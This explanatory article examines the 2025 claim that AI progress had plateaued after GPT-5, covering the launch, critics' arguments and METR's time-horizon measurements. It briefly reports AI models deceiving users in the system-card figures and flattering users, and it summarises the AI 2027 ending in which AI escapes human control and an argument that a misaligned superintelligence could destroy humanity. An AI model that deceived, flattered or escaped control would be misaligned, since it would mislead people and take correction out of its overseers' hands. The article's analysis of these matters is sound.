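# The 2025 claim that AI had plateaued after GPT-5, and its use against AI safety advocates

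## What happened when GPT-5 was released, and what was at stake?

GPT-5 is a family of AI models that the American company OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised high expectations for it, and many users and commentators found it disappointing. Some of them took it as evidence that AI capabilities had stopped improving much, or soon would. This "plateau reading" quickly reached Washington, where White House officials argued that it proved wrong the people who warned of near-term artificial general intelligence. Over the following months, the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of rapid AI progress, moved later, and critics treated that as a retreat.

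### AGI, timelines and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary enough that two people can agree about what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Goldman 2025, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*). Semafor's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it major upgrade from previous models* gives a stricter definition, requiring human-level performance in all cognitive tasks. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman is afraid of OpenAI's GPT-5 creation*, OpenAI's partnership agreement with Microsoft ties AGI to a system's ability to generate $100 billion in profits.

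A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given milestone, such as AGI. Short-timeline forecasters give AGI a substantial probability of arriving within a few years. They usually spread their probability over many years rather than naming a single date, and people summarise that spread by its median or its mode. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, and the mode is the single most likely year.

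The mode and median of a forecast can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. The forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still think AGI probably won't arrive by the end of 2028.

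Takeoff is the period in which AI speeds up its own development by doing more and more of the research that produces its successors. It could take years, or it could be rapid and last months or less. A rapid takeoff would leave companies and governments very little time to notice and correct a mistake, so people who worry about AI care about how fast takeoff happens as well as when it begins.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors put these ideas into a story, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over coding and then AI research during 2027. A rapid takeoff follows, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival, and humanity loses control of its AI systems and dies. In the other, the company slows down long enough to keep control. Kokotajlo and his co-authors presented the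 scenario as one concrete path among several, but many readers mainly remembered the year in the title.

### The standing of AI safety advocates after GPT-4

AI safety advocates argue that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and that precautions are needed now. They include academics and people who work at non-profit organisations and AI companies. They disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive. Critics often call them "doomers".

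GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, greatly improved the standing of AI safety advocates. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an essay that argues against the plateau claim, gives the background. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had been little more than a proof of concept. GPT-4 looked useful, and companies such as Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley built it into their products. Soon afterwards Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern neural networks, began to warn in public that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in frontier AI research. Hundreds of leading researchers and the heads of the major AI companies signed a separate declaration that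 reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Few of these people thought GPT-4 itself was about to cause a disaster. Obsolete attributes the new attention largely to a perception that AI was further along than most people had realised and was moving faster than almost anyone had expected. The attention that politicians and the press paid to the case for precautions evidently depended on how impressive a product felt on its first day, although the case itself does not. A successor to GPT-4 that felt ordinary could therefore take much of that attention away, whatever it showed about the risk.

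### What Altman promised

Many people in the industry had expected GPT-5 in 2024, about a year after GPT-4, but it took longer. In the meantime, Altman made promises about it. In 2024 he said "with a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be smarter than GPT-4, which he said "kind of sucks".

In July 2025 Altman went further, telling the comedian Theo Von on a podcast that he had given GPT-5 a question he did not understand himself and that it had answered perfectly. "I felt useless relative to the AI," he said, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman says AI might one day solve questions* (2025). In the same conversation he brought up the Manhattan Project and spoke of scientists who look at their creation and ask "What have we done?" A Windows Central headline linked those remarks to GPT-5. The article is more careful, because Altman never specified what about GPT-5 worried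 him and may have been talking about AI in general.

At a press briefing on 6 August, the day before the launch, Altman said that GPT-3 had felt to him like a high school student and GPT-4 like a college student, while GPT-5 was the first to feel like an expert with a PhD, according to Arise News' *Altman unveils GPT-5, calling it pretty much unimaginable in human history*. He told reporters that GPT-5 was not AGI, partly because it could not learn continuously. But he also called it "a significant step along the path to AGI" and, at another point, "very A.G.I.-like", according to Krietzberg's *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*.

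The school comparison probably did more harm than any of the grander remarks. It encouraged people to expect that GPT-5 would surpass GPT-4 by about as much as GPT-4 had surpassed GPT-3, and that they would notice the difference in ordinary use.

### The launch

Five minutes into the livestream on 7 August, OpenAI showed a bar chart of test scores in which the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% were the same height and the bar for 52.8% was taller than both. A later chart, on how often models deceive their users, had a shorter bar for 50.0 than for 47.4. Both errors appear in FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025). The first made GPT-5 look better than it was, since 52.8% was one of its scores and 69.1% was its predecessor's. The second probably made it look worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical document released with the model, gives a deception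 rate on coding tasks of 17% for GPT-5's reasoning model and 47% for the older o3, which suggests that the short bar was right and its label was wrong. Altman called it a "mega chart screwup" in a post quoted in Futurism's *Off the Charts*, and OpenAI corrected the charts in its blog post. He later blamed errors by tired staff.

The router caused the more serious trouble. ChatGPT's menu of models had become confusing, and OpenAI wanted to spare users the choice. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a system in which a fast model answers most questions and a slower reasoning model takes the harder ones. The router picks between them for each request, based on the type of conversation, how complex the question is, whether the answer needs tools, and whether the user has asked for more thought (by typing "think hard about this", for example).

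VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* reported Altman's admission that on the first day the router, which switched between models, had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", making GPT-5 seem "way dumber" than it was. Users meanwhile posted examples of elementary mistakes, such as a failure to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11. ChatGPT did not make clear which model had produced an answer, so nobody could tell from a screenshot whether the reasoning model had been used. The examples are therefore poor evidence of the best that GPT-5 could do, though they are fair evidence of what people received that day.

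When OpenAI released GPT-5, it also removed five older models from ChatGPT at once, without warning users. One of them was GPT-4o, which had been the default. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* describes the reaction as the largest user backlash in the company's history. Much of the backlash concerned GPT-5's personality, which people found cold. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that one user compared it to an "overworked secretary" and another wrote of having lost an only friend overnight.

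The change of tone was partly deliberate. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter less, and in tests designed to provoke flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. The company noted in its launch post that such reductions can make users less satisfied. Complaints about the new tone reflect users' attachment to a product and are very little evidence of whether AI capabilities had stalled.

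On 8 August, Altman conceded that the launch had been "a little more bumpy than we hoped for" and let paying Plus subscribers use GPT-4o again. OpenAI promised to show more clearly which model was answering and to let users switch on the reasoning model by hand. At a dinner with reporters on 14 August, Altman said, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," in the wording that Roytburg takes from The Verge. Platformer, working from handwritten notes taken in a loud restaurant, has "definitely screwed some things up". In both versions he was admitting mistakes in the rollout, and he did not say that the model had failed. He told the same reporters that revenue from OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build on its models, had roughly doubled in the 48 hours after the release, though that figure comes from the company itself.

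### What GPT-5 was

The single name covered several models. OpenAI's system card matches each of them to the older model that it succeeded:

| Older model | GPT-5 model | Role |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | Fast answers to most questions |
| o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Longer reasoning on hard questions |
| o3 Pro | gpt-5-thinking-pro | The same reasoning model with more computing power per answer |
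| GPT-4o-mini | gpt-5-main-mini | Smaller substitute once a user reaches the usage limit |
| o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Smaller substitute for the reasoning model |
| GPT-4.1-nano | gpt-5-thinking-nano | Smallest version, for developers |

Cost shaped this design. OpenAI offered GPT-5 to both free users and subscribers, and Quartz's *OpenAI launches GPT-5 with 'PhD-level' intelligence and aggressive pricing* describes this as the first time the company had made its most powerful technology available without a subscription. OpenAI reported that the reasoning model outperformed o3 while producing 50 to 80% less text, which makes each answer cheaper to generate. According to Obsolete, processing a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) cost $37.50 on GPT-4 and $3.44 on GPT-5. Altman also told the reporters at dinner that OpenAI had better models but lacked the computing capacity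 to offer them. If that is true, GPT-5 was the best model OpenAI could serve to hundreds of millions of people, and its quality sets only a lower bound on what the company could build in August 2025.

OpenAI classed gpt-5-thinking as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities, and switched on additional safeguards. It did this as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

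The name GPT-5 also hid much of the progress since GPT-4. Between the two, OpenAI released GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and, numbered separately, the reasoning models o1 and o3. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train reasoning models to work through a long chain of steps before they answer. The o1 model, released in 2024, brought large gains on hard problems in mathematics, programming and science. That December OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best scores on some of the hardest tests by a further ten percentage points or more. Obsolete argues that OpenAI could have called that model GPT-5, and that it would probably have seemed to deserve the name.

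OpenAI chose otherwise, so people expected GPT-5 to show 29 months of progress, even though much of that progress was already available in earlier models. Subscribers who had used o3 since the spring saw a modest upgrade. Free users gained access to an OpenAI reasoning model for the first time, but on launch day the router often failed to call it. Neither group was in a good position to judge how far AI had come since March 2023.

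### Main events, April 2025 to April 2026

- April 2025: Kokotajlo and his co-authors publish *AI 2027*. OpenAI releases o3 to its subscribers.
- July 2025: Altman talks about GPT-5 on Theo Von's podcast.
- 7 August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5 and withdraws the older models from ChatGPT.
- 8 August 2025: Altman acknowledges the problems and restores GPT-4o for Plus subscribers.
- 9 August 2025: David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, writes on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong".
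- 11 August 2025: Trump confirms that Nvidia may sell its H20 chips to China, a reversal of export policy that Nvidia had first announced in July.
- 12 August 2025: Axios' *AI+* (2025) reports that GPT-5 has "landed with a thud" despite strong benchmark scores.
- 14 August 2025: Altman admits to reporters that OpenAI botched parts of the rollout.
- November 2025: Kokotajlo writes that progress has been somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and that his own dates have moved later.
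- December 2025: The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, publishes a new forecasting model with later dates.
- January 2026: Newspapers report the revision, and critics present it as a retreat.
- April 2026: The AI Futures Project publishes a further update of its timelines.

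## What did commentators conclude from GPT-5?

Commentators used GPT-5 to support four separate claims, and many of them moved from one to the next without noticing the gap:

- The product disappointed.
- Scaling, which means making models bigger and training them on more data with more computing power, has stopped paying off.
- AI will not get much better soon.
- The people who forecast AGI or catastrophe were wrong.

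None of these claims implies the one below it. Users may dislike a good model because the company botched its launch. Companies may find other ways to improve AI when scaling gets too expensive. Even a real slowdown of a year or two would be weak evidence against a forecast for 2035.

### A disappointing product

There is plenty of evidence that GPT-5 disappointed people. Two days after the launch, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, which collected examples of the model's mistakes. It struggled, for instance, to follow the rules of chess and to get the parts of objects right in images. Marcus granted that it was "not a terrible model" and that it had answered several of his own questions correctly. But he complained that it was barely better than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a month earlier, whereas GPT-4 had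 been a radical advance on GPT-3. GPT-5 did worse than Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles.

Marcus also pointed to the betting site Polymarket, where OpenAI's chance of having the best AI model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. The drop is good evidence of disappointment with OpenAI, but the traders were betting that a rival would be ahead, not that AI had stalled.

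Dave Karpf, in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*, compared the release to Apple's Vision Pro headset, which was technically impressive but fell far short of what enthusiasts had promised for a year. He argued that critics were only holding GPT-5 to the standard its boosters had set. That standard is a fair way to judge Altman's promises but a poor way to judge the speed of AI progress, because the same model would have passed if Altman had promised less.

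The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) saw GPT-5 as a continuation of the steady, incremental improvement of the previous two or three years. He blamed the backlash on the name, "5" instead of something like 4.6, and on the way Altman and others had talked. If Evans is right, people could have been disappointed even without a slowdown.

### Has scaling stopped paying off?

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, brought the argument about scaling to a wide audience in a *New Yorker* article that August. His blog post about the article, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, gives the main steps. In pretraining, a model learns from vast amounts of text. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were large advances because each was bigger than its predecessor and trained on more text. After GPT-4, companies kept scaling up but got smaller gains, so from the autumn of 2024 they turned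 to post-training, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task. Newport compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. Post-training produced the reasoning models o1 and o3.

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise badly to problems unlike those in their training data, a difficulty known as distribution shift. In his August post he cited a new Arizona State University study, which found that step-by-step reasoning in language models breaks down outside the training data. He thinks more scale would not fix this, and he wants researchers to combine neural networks with symbolic systems that hold explicit models of the world.

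In September Marcus repeated the argument in a *New York Times* essay, "The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking", writing that GPT-5 "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam". The journalist Shakeel Hashim objected on X that Marcus had never told readers that GPT-5 was not a scaled-up model. Marcus replied that it was surely bigger than GPT-4, and that if OpenAI had chosen not to scale, this was even more reason to think the company knew returns were diminishing.

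Marcus's reply is partly persuasive. A company that had raised billions of dollars on the promise of scaling would probably have built a bigger model if it had expected a large enough benefit. But OpenAI also had hundreds of millions of users to serve, so it had a strong reason to keep the model cheap even if a bigger one would have been much better. If OpenAI mostly optimised GPT-5 for cost, the model can't show "decisively" what happens when a company scales up. GPT-4.5, which was larger and far more expensive, is a better test, and it supports the narrower conclusion that increasing size alone had become an expensive way to improve a model.

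Michael Rovatsos, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, based a similar argument on GPT-5's router. In the university's 11 August article *GPT-5: has AI just plateaued?*, he suggested that the router "may well be an admission" that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could not improve much further. He also speculated that the new reasoning model might just query existing models repeatedly. Neither point is strong evidence. A router also made commercial sense because it saved computing power on easy questions.

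### Would AI stop getting better?

Newport then asked whether current AI might be "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". The trouble with pretraining would support that conclusion only if post-training could not make up the difference. He argued that it could not, because it improved results on particular benchmarks without making models much more useful. He relied partly on Marcus, who said he didn't hear many companies saying that 2025 models were a lot more useful to them than 2024 models. This is the weakest part of Newport's case, because it is one critic's impression of what companies were saying.

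*New Scientist* offered numbers. Its headline said that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the reporter Alex Wilkins wrote that on many benchmarks GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Obsolete asked him which benchmarks he meant, and he named two:

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44% | 86% | A few points higher |
| HumanEval (coding) | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |

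Neither test could have shown another leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, however capable GPT-5 was, because GPT-4 already scored too close to the maximum. This problem is called benchmark saturation. On MMLU, GPT-4 scored 42 points higher than GPT-3, which left only 14 points for any later model to gain. On HumanEval, GPT-4 failed 33% of the problems and GPT-5 failed 6.6%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of five even though the rise in the score looks modest.

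The *Financial Times* asked, "Is AI hitting a wall?" and quoted Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy, as saying it made sense that people would focus more on applications of AI than on abstract ideas like AGI as the applications became more useful. The article left out part of his statement, which he then posted in full on X. He had gone on to say that the technology was "still proceeding very rapidly" and that current systems were very limited compared with what was coming. Without that part, the quote sounds like an insider conceding that AGI had faded from view. According to Obsolete, the newspaper restored the missing part but did not mention the change in a correction.

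Obsolete concluded that the *Financial Times* had settled on its story in advance. The newspaper's cut to a quotation doesn't prove that, since editors often shorten quotations. But the cut made a man who thought progress was fast appear to hold the opposite view, and people who read the first version had no way to know what he actually thought.

Karpf drew a curve that shoots upwards, then zoomed out to show that it was only the lower part of an S-curve, which flattens later. An exponential curve and the start of an S-curve do look alike, so nobody can tell from the early part alone when the flattening will come. Karpf also called his curve a "diffusion-of-innovation story", meaning one about how people take up a new product. Adoption can level off while the technology is still improving, or continue to spread for years after the technology has stopped improving.

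All of this commentary drew conclusions about a whole industry from one company's product. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, replied that much of the progress had already come with o1 and o3. He also quoted an observer of one benchmark index who thought OpenAI was slowing down while Anthropic was making steady progress and Google had just had a breakthrough.

The word "wall" added to the confusion. Marcus had used it in the title of a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and in August 2025 he defined it as "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." That definition allows for a lot of progress, but a newspaper reader who sees that AI is hitting a wall will probably think AI has stopped improving.

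Several of the articles also relied on one another or on the same sources. Newport quoted Marcus in the *New Yorker*. Joe Wilkins's Futurism article, *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already Hit Peak AI*, with the subheading "Progress is slowing down to a crawl", relied on Marcus's comments to the *New Yorker* and also quoted Rovatsos. Rovatsos had written only that a shift in AI was possible, and he had welcomed it as a chance to build systems that people could control. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s Waterloo?*, then cited Futurism, CNN and the *New Yorker* as signs that the press had come round to his view. In September, Quillette's *ChatGPT-5 and the Limits of Machine Intelligence* (2025) called the disillusion "a philosophical wake-up call" and described how industry insiders had reluctantly acknowledged Marcus's work. Much of this coverage repeated Marcus's longstanding argument,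 so it adds little to the evidence he had already given.

### Were the forecasters wrong?

Karpf criticized both OpenAI and the people who feared its success. In his account, "boomers", who expect AI to bring enormous benefits, and "doomers" both believe that superhuman machines are close because they assume the recent pace of improvement will continue. His examples were *AI 2027* and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 had forecast AGI by 2027 based on "straight lines on a graph". He summed up the reasoning behind *AI 2027* as a belief that each GPT was ten times better than the last and that more scale would keep this going forever.

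That summary leaves out the scenario's main mechanism, which is AI systems taking over AI research. Scaling is only part of how they become able to do so. Evidence of diminishing returns to scaling would still make it less likely that AI systems will be able to do the research by 2027. But refuting the scenario requires addressing whether they can take over the research, and Karpf did not address this.

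Marcus claimed in August that even some people in the industry were realising that "AGI in 2027" had been "marketing, not reality". In the *New York Times* he wrote that the chances of AGI by 2027 now seemed remote. He also wrote that Altman had implied GPT-5 could be tantamount to AGI. Altman had encouraged that hope, but he had said outright before the launch that GPT-5 was not AGI. *AI 2027* did not have AGI arriving in 2025 either, so the fact that GPT-5 was not AGI did not contradict it.

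Marcus himself was open to AGI arriving in 8 to 15 years, which few readers of that essay would have guessed. He wrote on X that people who thought AGI was impossible and people who thought it was imminent were equally wrong. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked him about someone who thought it was 4 to 15 years away, Marcus answered, "8-15 and we might reach an agreement." He added that four years still seemed very unlikely because researchers weren't addressing many of the core problems.

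Counted from 2025, Marcus's range runs from 2033 to 2040. He had serious reasons for disagreeing with forecasters who expected AGI within a few years. But a government that accepted his estimate would still have to prepare for AGI within fifteen years, and possibly within eight. The essay gave no such dates, so readers could easily have concluded that the best-known sceptic considered AGI a fantasy.

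### The bubble and the retreat from "AGI"

Fears of an investment bubble in the same month also made the claim of a plateau more convincing. Fortune (2025) reported GPT-5's disappointing reception alongside warnings that the market values of Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies were no longer justified by their earnings. It also reported that the economist Torsten Slok had found that data centre spending contributed as much to American economic growth in the first half of 2025 as consumer spending, which makes up 70% of the economy.

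Karpf thought that belief in endless rapid progress was sustaining this investment. At his dinner with reporters, Altman said that OpenAI would eventually spend trillions of dollars on data centres. He also said that the company was profitable on inference (running models it had already trained), but a colleague he asked to confirm this would say only "pretty close". Karpf argued that investors would accept such a gap between spending and earnings only if they expected the next models to transform the economy.

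He may well be right about the finances, but it doesn't follow that AI had reached a plateau. Investors overpaid for internet companies in the late 1990s, and the internet kept improving after the crash. A crash in AI shares could slow AI progress by cutting off the money for chips and data centres, but that slowdown would come after the crash. The reasoning also risked being circular, because commentators treated GPT-5 as a sign of a bubble, and talk of a bubble then made it easier to believe that AI had peaked.

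Commentators also said that AI executives had stopped talking about AGI. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by the summer he was calling it "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but in August he urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, names the GPT-5 launch as one of the biggest causes of the change.

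The people building AI had reasons to stop saying "AGI" other than losing faith in it, so the change of vocabulary is poor evidence of what the industry believed. The term had no agreed definition, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would reduce Microsoft's access to OpenAI's future technology if its board declared that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told Goldman that Altman was avoiding the word to avoid regulation, though Tegmark was guessing at Altman's motives. People at Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still calling themselves "AGI-pilled" at the time.

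### The academic version

Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis made the case against the forecasters in an academic paper, *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025. He argued against *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published that September in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

El Louadi thinks both works depend on the same chain of events. The mathematician I. J. Good described the first step in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than humans at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on. This would produce a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's. The superintelligence would be misaligned, with goals its makers never intended, and would destroy humanity in pursuing them.

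He then compares the chain with what researchers had observed by late 2025. No AI system had kept improving itself without human help, and humans had devised every major new design. He argues that performance had risen smoothly with computing power, with no sudden acceleration. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6. He sees the faults of current models, such as making things up and flattering users, as ordinary engineering problems. He concludes that the fear of extinction is "speculative ideology" that distracts people from harms AI is already causing.

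Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The MMLU figures have the same ceiling problem as *New Scientist*'s. The smooth line in El Louadi's main graph is labelled "observed", but he calculated it from the growth in computing power, using a 2020 formula that predicts a model's error rate. The line would look the same even if AI systems had begun to discover better training methods. He quotes a "McKenzie et al." to support his verdict that self-improvement is irrelevant under current training methods, but that source is not in his reference list.

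The larger problem is concluding that predictions of an intelligence explosion are unfounded because nobody has observed one yet. An observation counts against a hypothesis only if the hypothesis made that observation less likely. *AI 2027* puts the automation of AI research in 2027, so it and El Louadi's view both predict no intelligence explosion by November 2025, and the absence of one by then doesn't favor either.

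The same reasoning applies to a forecaster who spreads the probability over many years. Suppose that in early 2025 she gives an intelligence explosion a 2% chance of starting before December 2025, a 48% chance of starting between then and the end of 2035, and a 50% chance of starting later or not at all. If none has started by December 2025, she removes the 2% and rescales the rest, so her probability of an explosion by the end of 2035 falls from 50% to 48/98, or about 49%. El Louadi is right that she should become more sceptical, but only by about one percentage point.

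El Louadi treats the sixty years since Good's article as further evidence against an intelligence explosion. Those years would be strong evidence if an explosion had been possible in each of them. But Good's claim was about what would happen once a machine could outdo humans at designing machines, and no such machine existed in 1975 or 2005. El Louadi's own evidence that humans still made all the breakthroughs suggests that none existed in 2025 either, so Good's claim had not been tested.

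El Louadi's argument is effective against claims of certainty. Anyone who says that superhuman AI will definitely kill everyone needs much stronger evidence than a chain of events nobody has seen, which is a real difficulty for Yudkowsky and Soares. It is less of a difficulty for *AI 2027*, which includes an ending in which humans keep control. El Louadi also concedes near the end that data through 2025 "doesn't rule out future acceleration", and he recommends assigning a low probability to catastrophe in the near term. That position is defensible, and much more modest than calling the risk ideology. Only weeks earlier, in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) had described the trajectory in *AI 2027* as "empirically grounded", although they too said that nobody had validated the idea of an intelligence explosion.

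### Critics who wanted opposite things

El Louadi wants governments to do more about AI, especially about lost jobs, biased systems and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. He fears that talk of extinction lets those companies pose as the only ones competent to keep AI safe. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, makes a related argument that talk of a race to AGI makes the technology seem inevitable and gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing systems harm people. Marcus complained in his August post that the industry's promises to Congress about regulation had turned out to be bogus.

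The White House officials who called AGI overhyped that August agreed with these critics that it was not imminent. But they drew nearly the opposite conclusion about what governments should do, and wanted fewer restrictions on AI companies.

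## Was AI progress slowing down in 2025?

These critics all relied on the claim that AI progress had slowed or soon would, whatever they wanted governments to do. The measurements available in August 2025 gave that claim little support, and those from the following fifteen months are strong evidence against it. The critics had better evidence that models were improving faster on tests than in real work, and data from inside AI companies has since added to that evidence.

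### The comparison problem

Obsolete's main objection to the August coverage was that people compared GPT-5 with o3, Grok 4 and other models that were only a few months old, but had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. GPT-3 dated from May 2020, and the first ChatGPT, released in late 2022, relied on methods that were nearly a year old. Someone who switched from that ChatGPT to GPT-4 in March 2023 got more than a year of progress in one day. Competition then pushed companies to release models almost as soon as they had trained them, so users received later progress in smaller steps.

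The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is large. On a composite of leading benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69. By August 2025, at least 136 newer models had overtaken GPT-4 on that measure. GPT-5 could handle 400,000 tokens at a time, up from about 33,000 for GPT-4. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 9.3% in 2024, while OpenAI reported almost 97% for GPT-5 Pro without tools.

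Progress on the coding test HumanEval appears to slow when measured in points gained, but it accelerates when measured by the reduction in errors, which fell about threefold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and fivefold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. There is no strong reason to prefer either measure, because a saturated test is poorly suited to comparing the two steps.

Researchers respond to saturation by writing harder tests, but scores on a new test aren't comparable with scores on the old one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this leaves no common scale for plotting a long-term trend. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tried to solve the problem by measuring every task by how long people take to complete it.

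### How METR measures time horizons

No single test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025, so METR combined three. One contains 66 short software tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another, HCAST, contains longer tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The third, RE-Bench, contains research problems that most experts can make progress on in a full working day.

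METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human times, it mostly relies on expert estimates. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the model's passes and failures. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The number β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

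METR initially reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The 80% horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed four times out of five, was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.8, which means the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. At that rate, GPT-5 has roughly a one in four chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. A model with a two-hour horizon will therefore fail at many shorter tasks and succeed at some much longer ones.

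A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them much faster. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model can do any job that takes a person two hours. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the people it times are new to each task. Its two-hour tasks are therefore closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what someone familiar with the project could do. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, and much real work has neither.

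### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

In August 2025, METR estimated the time horizon at 9 seconds for GPT-3, about 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. It grew 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Obsolete took the smaller multiple as a sign of a relative slowdown, but noted that OpenAI had also taken five months less to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

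Doubling times account for the different gaps between releases. A doubling time is the months between two releases divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor.

| Step | Months between releases | Growth in 50% horizon | Doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 | 33× | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 27× | 4.8 | 6.1 |

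So the horizon doubled slightly faster on the way to GPT-5, but the difference is too small to mean much. With METR's more exact figure of 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, the two doubling times become 6.6 and 6.2 months, so the pace was probably about the same.

The same arithmetic explains why GPT-5 felt like a small upgrade to people who already used the best models. OpenAI had released o3, with a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, less than four months earlier. If horizons double every six or seven months, they should grow to about 1.5 times their length in that time, and GPT-5's horizon was 1.5 times o3's. By contrast, when early ChatGPT users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the horizon of the model they used rose from 36 seconds to 5 minutes, a more than eightfold increase.

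Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, published a week after the release, described GPT-5 as a perfect fit to METR's exponential trend. AI could be progressing at its usual speed and still fall short of the most aggressive forecast, *AI 2027*. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 was at 25 minutes in August.

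In January 2026, METR (2026) re-measured GPT-5, the original GPT-4 and a dozen other models after expanding its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours increased from 14 to 31. METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose to 3 hours 34 minutes and its estimate of GPT-4's fell to 3.5 minutes, which shortened the doubling time between them to 4.9 months. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. With that correction, the doubling time is a little over five months.

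METR's estimates are very uncertain. Its January interval for GPT-5 ran from about two hours to eight, and its interval for GPT-4 ran from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. But even the low end for GPT-5 and the high end for GPT-4 give a doubling time of about seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend since 2019. METR didn't re-measure GPT-3, so its results on the new tasks can't show whether progress was faster after GPT-4 than before it.

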